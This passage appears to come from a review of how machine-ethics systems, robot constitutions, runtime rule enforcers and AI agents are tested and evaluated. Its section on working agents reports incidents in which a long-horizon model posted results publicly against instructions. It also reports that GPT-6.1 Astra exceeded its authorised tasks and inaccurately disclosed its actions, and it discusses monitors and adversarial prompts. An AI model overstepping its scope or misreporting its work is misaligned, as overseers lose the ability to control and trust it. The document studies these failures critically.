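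| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws after ten amendments | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 rules from pictures | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules after five amendments | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 rules from pictures after ten amendments | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline figure, 84.3%, is the average in the last row. With the normal prompt, that constitution improved agreement by only about four points. "Do no harm" alone scored 86.3%, and a short constitution based on what a good person would do scored 88.8%. Most of the judgement therefore came from the model. Sermanet and colleagues also note that the question about undesirability is more ambiguous, which puts the model without a constitution at a disadvantage. Because they compared 339 constitutions on the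 same questions, the best one's lead is probably partly due to luck.

The gain with the adversarial prompt is larger but harder to interpret. Without a constitution, the prompt tells the model to give wrong answers, so a low score mostly means that it followed instructions. With a constitution, the prompt still tells the model to follow the rules, which an attacker who controlled it would probably not do. The test is more useful for finding rules that leave little to interpretation. "Do not exit the fenced area" means the same thing regardless of what a model considers good, but the score for the constitution about a good person fell from 88.8% to 61.3%.

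Amendment improved the 32 rules but made Asimov's laws worse, so its effect needs checking each time. It also makes constitutions long. The best-scoring one runs to roughly 50,000 words, too long for a nurse to read, which defeats much of the purpose of writing rules in ordinary language. A separate constitution, based on science fiction instead of the pictures, averaged 82.3% with about 2,000 words, which seems a much better trade-off.

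On the injury questions, six rules derived from the pictures raised Gemini's agreement with human voters from 89.7% to 94.7%, while Asimov's laws lowered it to 87.6%. Voters had labelled only 163 of these questions, so the five-point gain amounts to about eight answers. Their votes may not represent other places or cultures, and Sermanet and colleagues expect each organisation to collect labels from the people its robots will serve.

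The benchmark also tests vision less than it seems to, because a model can often judge an instruction from its text alone. To avoid this, the researchers collected 159 further instructions by hand, such as "place finger under this", but these have no human votes. In a live trial over video calls, the model correctly allowed a knife to be used on a banana and objected when a hand was on the board instead. On another occasion it objected to cutting a banana because it classed the banana as fragile.

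None of these tests required a robot to act. The researchers propose a separate "safety brain" that would check each command before it reached the robot's body, but they did not build it. They tested a second check on seven driving situations, assuming the main model had already issued its command. Without a constitution, the checking model got five of the seven right when asked plainly, and all seven after the researchers improved the wording of the request. A second check may therefore matter more than a constitution, though seven cases are too few to be sure.

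### Rules around a language-model agent

A language-model agent plans steps and carries them out through software tools or a machine. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing rules that an enforcer applies to such an agent while it runs. Each rule has a trigger, conditions and a response. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user before sending the money. The enforcer can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action, or have the language model re-examine its plan.

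These rules resemble SLEEC rules but have no "unless" clauses. If one rule requires an action and another stops the agent, the language has no ranking to determine which one applies.

The researchers first tested hand-written rules on a coding agent, using 750 risky requests in 25 categories. By their counts, the agent tried to run a program 422 times and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts, or 79%. The paper reports over 90%, which matches these counts if one leaves out two categories where the agent's programs did not contain the fault in question. The researchers then acted as the user and decided which flagged programs could run. They judged about one in six to be harmless and therefore flagged unnecessarily.

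Without rules, the household agent completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With rules it completed none, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule lets the agent pour liquid only onto items listed as allowed to get wet. This protects a laptop, but it also stops the agent from watering a plant that is missing from the list.

The driving test covered only eight scenarios. The driving software, Apollo, obeyed the law in every run, but the rules came from earlier work on the same scenarios. The result therefore shows that AgentSpec can express those rules, but gives little evidence of how well they would work in unfamiliar traffic.

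Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code and prevented law-breaking in five of the eight driving scenarios. For household tasks, they report a precision of 95.56%, so nearly every intervention was justified, and a recall of 70.96%, so the rules missed about 29% of the hazards. Elsewhere they describe 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, which contradicts the recall figure. Some generated rules were crude. One banned pouring altogether, and another made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres.

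Checking the conditions took less than three milliseconds on average, while the coding agent took about 25 seconds per task. As with SLEEC@run.time, speed is not an obstacle.

AgentSpec mainly addresses safety, security and traffic law. GRACE, the 2026 design that learns reasons from a moral adviser, also places a guard around an agent. Its aim is more explicitly ethical, but it has no reported test results.

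### What developers learned from working agents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model that can work on a problem for long periods without supervision. The model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not captured, and OpenAI suspended access. In one case, it was instructed to post results only on an internal channel, but the public benchmark it was working on called for public submissions, and it posted the results publicly. This was partly an ordinary conflict between norms, and nothing made the user's instruction take priority.

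OpenAI then turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. A series of steps can lead to an unacceptable result even if each step looks harmless, as with the medicine robot's eight mild reminders. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

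The company tested these changes by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

This evidence comes from real work, which is rare in research on ethical feedback loops. However, OpenAI gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and it both operated the system and judged its failures. The replays came from the same incidents that had shaped the safeguards, and they did not always reproduce the original behaviour. How much the absence of serious incidents shows also depends on how reliably the monitoring would have detected them.

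An improvement in one model may not carry over to the next. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Later that month, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the newer model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

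The same model had become better at finishing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance persistence against staying within scope. The same trade-off applies to the medicine robot, since a robot that persists with a difficult task may also persist when a patient has refused. Training that rewards only completed tasks will tend to encourage both kinds of persistence.

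Revision loops also need accurate reports, because the people who review a rule need to know what happened. If a care robot reported that a patient had taken a tablet when she had not, nobody would look for a fault in the rule. A separate monitor should therefore keep the log, rather than the agent under review.

The tests changed what OpenAI released, so the company's own feedback loop worked at least once. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided what counted as a failure, and the press reports include no scores that outsiders could check.

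### A judge that can be wrong

A language model can apply a rule to situations that nobody listed. For example, one of the generated constitutions includes the rule "Avoid actions that could cause harm, distress, or confusion to humans", which covers the dizzy patient, the injured knee and many other cases. A SLEEC rule needs a separate condition for each case, and a sensor that can detect that condition.

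In return, the designer gives up most of the proofs. A model checker that can rule out a fourth offer cannot search every sentence a patient might say for signs of distress. Developers can measure how often a language model's judgements match people's on a sample of cases, but the rate may differ for other cases or cultures or, as the seven driving situations suggest, when the request is worded differently.

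The available scores are not directly comparable. SLEEC@run.time got full marks in its tests, but the expected answers came from its own rules, including the one that fails the patient with the injured knee. A less consistent judge might serve her better. The best-scoring robot constitution was tested against human votes and matched them 87.7% of the time with the normal prompt. A fair comparison would give both systems the same cases and use people's judgements as the expected answers, which none of these studies does.

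Adding a second model as a checker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose an agent proposes a harmful action once in 1,000 decisions and the checker misses one harmful action in ten. If their errors are independent, a harmful action gets through once in 10,000 decisions. If both models miss the same harms, the checker may catch almost nothing, leaving the rate close to one in 1,000. Developers who use the same model for both jobs should expect a rate nearer one in 1,000 unless tests show otherwise.

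Designers can combine the two approaches by using symbolic rules wherever a machine can check the condition directly. The medicine robot needs only a counter to stop at three offers, and a model checker can verify the counter's logic. But the robot needs a language model to recognise that a patient feels ill. A fixed rule can guarantee that the robot messages the nurse whenever the language model reports illness, but it can't guarantee that the model will recognise the illness.

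## How is success tested, and by whom?

A fair test of an ethical system needs expected answers that don't come from the system itself. Software testers call the source of those answers a test oracle, such as arithmetic when testing a calculator. De Sanctis and colleagues ran 750 cases, but they used the robot's own rules as the oracle.

### Where the right answers come from

Suppose the medicine robot falsely tells a reluctant patient that her daughter phoned and wants her to take her tablet, and the patient takes it. Whether the robot passes depends on where the testers get the answers they judge it against.

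If testers judge the robot by its own norms, it passes, because those norms cover only offers, waiting and calling the nurse. Such a test measures only whether the robot conforms to its norms. A formal proof likewise shows only conformance to a specification, and *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer et al., 2020) notes that it assumes a correct and widely accepted specification already exists.

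The law at least comes from people with public authority. Tolmeijer and colleagues consider it a useful source of restrictions in fields such as armed conflict, but it doesn't cover most everyday morality. Lying is usually legal, so the robot would probably pass again, although people would be outraged if "moral" machines constantly deceived them.

*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes the "ethical Turing test" that Anderson and colleagues advocate, in which a machine passes if enough of its answers match an ethicist's answers to the same dilemmas. Experts can notice things that the rule writers missed, but the result depends on which ethicist is chosen. If two ethicists agree on 80 of 100 cases, a machine whose answers always match the first's will match the second's on only 80.

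*On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, by Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues, mentions an older "moral Turing test", in which a blind observer compares a machine's behaviour with that of humans. The lying robot might do well on this test, since people tell such lies too.

Surveys can show what ordinary people would accept, which matters if they have to live with the robot. But moral views differ between cultures, and a majority can be wrong. Tolmeijer and colleagues give the example of slavery, which much of the world once accepted. The choice of respondents also matters, because relatives may forgive the robot's lie more readily than patients.

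An ethical theory can supply answers for cases that no survey has covered. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) presents a program that reasons from Kant's ethics, with tests of how faithfully it follows the philosophical literature. The program outperformed two other implementations. Kant rejected lying, so a faithful program should judge it wrong for a robot to lie to get a patient to take her medicine. The tests don't settle whether Kant was right about such a lie.

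Tolmeijer and colleagues warn against exaggerating these problems. They argue that hard dilemmas are rare and people mostly agree about ordinary cases, so designers can avoid much of the difficulty by limiting machines to mundane decisions. This is a good reply to worries about trolley problems, but it helps less with the dizzy patient, whose case was mundane and still easy to leave out of a test.

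### What the reviews counted

Tolmeijer and colleagues reviewed 49 papers that described machines with some ethical theory built in. Their survey is now mainly useful as history, but it has the clearest record of how researchers evaluated such machines. One paper describes two systems, which gives 50 entries in their table:

| Evaluation | Entries |
|---|---|
| Test against non-experts' judgements | 6 |
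| Test against experts' judgements | 5 |
| Test against both | 1 |
| Test against laws | 4 |
| Proof only | 9 |
| Informal, such as a few example scenarios | 14 |
| None | 11 |

Half the entries therefore have no evaluation or only an informal one (over half, according to the survey's text). The "laws" row is also weaker than it looks, because two of its four entries are robots from Winfield's group and the laws in question are Asimov's fictional ones.

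About a quarter of the systems used a robot, but the survey counts real and simulated robots together, so it's unclear how many used real ones. Few of the surveyed papers provided source code, which makes their results hard to reproduce.

The later review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, by Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, covers learning agents up to the start of 2024. It gives its sample size as 62 papers in one place and 48 in another. Its table of test settings includes 34 papers, and only two used even moderately sophisticated simulations, one of smart electricity grids and one of financial markets. Many of the others used small grid worlds. Different research teams rarely used the same setting. Papers that shared a setting often came from the same team, as did all four that used the civility game.

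Most researchers compared their agent with one that had no ethics. Beating such an agent shows that the method has an effect, but not that it works better than another team's method. Vishwanath and colleagues also questioned whether some of the tests concerned ethics. One involved a robot chef that learned what its owner liked to eat.

Work on ordinary software has a similar gap. In *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering*, Shahin, Hussain and colleagues (2021) examined 51 methods for building values such as privacy or fairness into software. Most of the methods apply early, when developers gather requirements and design the program, and only 14 come with a tool. Shahin and colleagues call for more attention to implementation and testing. However, they left out technical work on security and privacy and much of the research on fair machine learning, which may contain some of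 the missing tests.

Newer reviews cover language models and the agents built on them. According to *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers and found that the vast majority used ready-made scenarios that highlight the morally relevant facts. Such a scenario might read, "A patient refuses her tablet because yesterday's made her dizzy. Should the robot call the nurse?" Most models would get this right. On a ward, the robot would have to pick out the remark about dizziness from a morning of talk about breakfast and the weather. Ready-made scenarios don't test this ability, which Snoswell and colleagues call moral sensitivity.

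*EEFA* (2026) covers 67 papers and audits twelve benchmarks for AI agents. It also sets out a procedure for testing three agent systems, but leaves the tests themselves to future work.

### Letting people correct the test

Akintunde and colleagues at King's College London propose a way to improve the expected answers during testing. Their example is a self-driving vehicle that must make way for an ambulance.

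A program searches for situations in which ethical principles conflict, such as one where the vehicle can let the ambulance pass only by damaging another car. The vehicle's software responds to each situation, and a "conformance analyser" uses an ethical model to mark the response as a pass or a fail. People with a stake in the outcome then review a selection of the results. When they disagree with a mark, the case becomes a counterexample, and a learning algorithm adjusts the ethical model. The process repeats until it produces no more counterexamples. The vehicle may still fail many tests at that point, but the reviewers agree with those marks.

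The reviewers see passes as well as failures, which is probably the most valuable part of the design. A physiotherapist reviewing the coaching robot's passes might have come across the patient with the injured knee and rejected the mark.

The ethical model can follow any of three theories. The version based on duties gives each action a value and passes the vehicle if

value of the ideal action − value of the actual action ≤ ε

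In the example, blocking the ambulance has a value of −1, damaging a car −0.5 and hitting a person −2. Suppose the vehicle blocks the ambulance to avoid damaging a car. The ideal action was to damage the car, so the difference is −0.5 − (−1) = 0.5, and the vehicle fails if ε is less than 0.5. If making way would have meant hitting a pedestrian, blocking the ambulance was the ideal action, so the difference is 0 and the vehicle passes.

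The tolerance ε is itself an ethical choice, since a value of 0.6 would let the vehicle pass in both cases.

The consequence-based version adds up the effects on everyone involved, which can turn a failure under the duties into a pass. If the ambulance is carrying someone with a sprained wrist, a short delay might count as a harm of only 0.1, against 0.5 for the damaged car. Blocking the ambulance would then be the better choice and would pass.

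The third version, based on virtue, compares the vehicle with a "robotic saint", a set of examples of how an ideal driver behaves. Akintunde and colleagues suggest learning these examples from driving logs, with accidents as examples of what to avoid. But most drivers who avoid accidents still fall short of this ideal. They may sometimes block ambulances, and the vehicle would learn to do the same from their logs.

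Reviewers see only some of the results, and they may stop objecting because they are tired rather than satisfied. The researchers also don't try to resolve disagreements. Each person may train a separate ethical model, so a nurse's model and a patient's model could mark the same reminder differently. The nurse and patient would at least have a specific case to discuss. Akintunde and colleagues particularly want to help people with little power over how such systems are designed.

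The framework is a proposal, and their paper reports no test of a system. They planned to try it on autonomous vehicles in simulation.

### How hard is an ethical situation?

The ASIMOV programme at the US defence agency DARPA (not Google's benchmark of the same name) aims to measure whether autonomous weapons can follow ethical norms. DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin, Kitware and the University of New South Wales, to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready a system is to handle it. Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* describes a 24-month programme in two phases and compares its aim to the scale engineers use to rate a technology's maturity.

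DARPA's *ASIMOV* programme does not build weapons and, according to its web page, its demonstrations will be virtual. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". The standard is "military operational values", which include following the commander's intent. A system may therefore score well by doing what its commander wanted, even if the commander was wrong to want it.

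Two papers from 2026 acknowledge DARPA funding and have co-authors from companies with ASIMOV contracts, though neither names ASIMOV. One of them, *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), tests a simulated drone that searches an area for military targets and reports them. The paper starts from five principles for military AI (that it be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) and breaks them down into 135 things that a simulator can measure.

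Diller and colleagues ran the drone in 215 configurations at 12 levels of difficulty. It was good at detecting objects, distinguishing civilians from enemies and completing its mission. But it often marked targets near civilians when it should have held back, even at low difficulty. They conclude that nobody should use it where civilians are likely to be present.

The failure is unsurprising because the listed conditions for engaging a target concern how clearly the drone has seen it and don't mention bystanders. Still, the result is a good argument for scoring ethics separately from the task, since someone who looked only at mission success would have approved this drone.

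The scoring method has a serious weakness. Each measured item has a difficulty from 0 to 100. The score for a run is the lowest difficulty among the items that the drone passed, and a second figure, "confidence", is the share it passed. Diller and colleagues give this example:

| | Item of difficulty 30 | Item of difficulty 50 | Item of difficulty 80 | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
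| Run 1 | pass | pass | pass | 30 | 100% |
| Run 2 | fail | pass | pass | 50 | 67% |
| Average | | | | 40 | 83% |

This drone scores 40 because it failed the easiest item, whereas a drone that passed everything in both runs would score 30. The researchers acknowledge that a failure can raise the score and rely on the lower confidence to reveal it, so anyone who publishes the score without the confidence would mislead buyers. Confidence also counts every item equally, so missing a vehicle lowers it as much as marking a target beside a child.

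"Ethical difficulty" can also mean something fairly narrow. In the paper's main example, it depends on daylight, rain, fog and altitude, which determine how hard it is to see. But a decision can be morally hard even in perfect weather. The tests near bystanders come closer to the intended meaning because they varied the number of civilians and how close they were.

Diller and colleagues wrote both the drone's software and the test, so the assessment was not independent. They acknowledge that breaking down the principles takes a lot of expert work and that a simulator can't measure some things, such as whether a physical kill switch is reliable.

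*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), on language models that support military decisions, reasonably concludes that such benchmarks can reveal a system's tendencies before anyone uses it, but can't settle who is responsible for its actions or fully predict its behaviour in a real conflict.

### A language model in place of the public

The other DARPA-funded paper addresses cost. Simulations take time and stakeholders are busy, so Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEED-SET*, look for the few situations most worth testing. They use two statistical models, each of which gives both a prediction and its uncertainty. The first predicts measurable results, such as cost or fire damage. The second predicts which results a stakeholder would prefer, based on choices between pairs. The next test is the one with the highest total of three things:

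- how much it would teach the first model
- how much it would teach the second model
- how highly the stakeholder would probably rate the result

One case study is about where to install small power sources on an electricity grid. There are 20 possible locations, each with its own power limit, and the results include cost and how well the grid serves neglected areas. The method found up to twice as many of the best test cases as the alternatives did, by the researchers' measures.

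The stakeholder in these experiments was GPT-4o, a language model. Parashar and colleagues told it to put neglected areas first and cost second. They then scored the search with their own formula, coverage of neglected areas minus half the cost, which approximates the same instruction. The experiment therefore shows that the method can find what it is set to search for. They confirm that no human subjects took part, though they also applied the method to an existing data set of people's travel choices.

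In another case study, the results held up when the researchers changed the language model or the wording of the prompt. This is evidence of consistency, but a consistent stand-in can still differ from the residents it represents, and only the residents can show whether it does.

The method also assumes that people state their preferences truthfully, that those preferences stay fixed, and that the researchers know in advance everything worth measuring. The last assumption is the riskiest, because measurements that cover only tablets taken and reminders given won't show that a patient feels ill.

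### Tests with people, and by outsiders

Tolmeijer and colleagues' table includes a governor by Shim, Arkin and Pettinati (2017) for a robot that mediates between a patient and a caregiver. It is the only medical system in the table that researchers tested against non-experts' judgements. The table lists the type of test, but not the number of participants or what they thought.

The choice of participants could decide the result of a trial of a robot like this. If the robot interrupts an argument, the caregiver may be grateful and the patient embarrassed, so researchers who asked only caregivers could count the interruption as a success. To reach level 4, they would need to ask both caregivers and patients.

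Akintunde and colleagues cite IEEE 7000-2021, an engineering standard that sets out a process for addressing ethical concerns during system design. An assessor could check whether a company had followed this process, perhaps from its records, but would learn little about how the finished robot behaves. The standard could still be useful during design, since designers who follow a careful process are more likely to notice a case that nobody has listed.

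Outsiders can also check a result by repeating it, if they have the original code or at least the same test. De Sanctis and colleagues have made this easier by releasing their diabetes-coaching scenario and its rules as a benchmark. Teams that use it should keep the situations but replace the expected answers. Patients and physiotherapists could supply better ones, and 750 short cases would not take them long.
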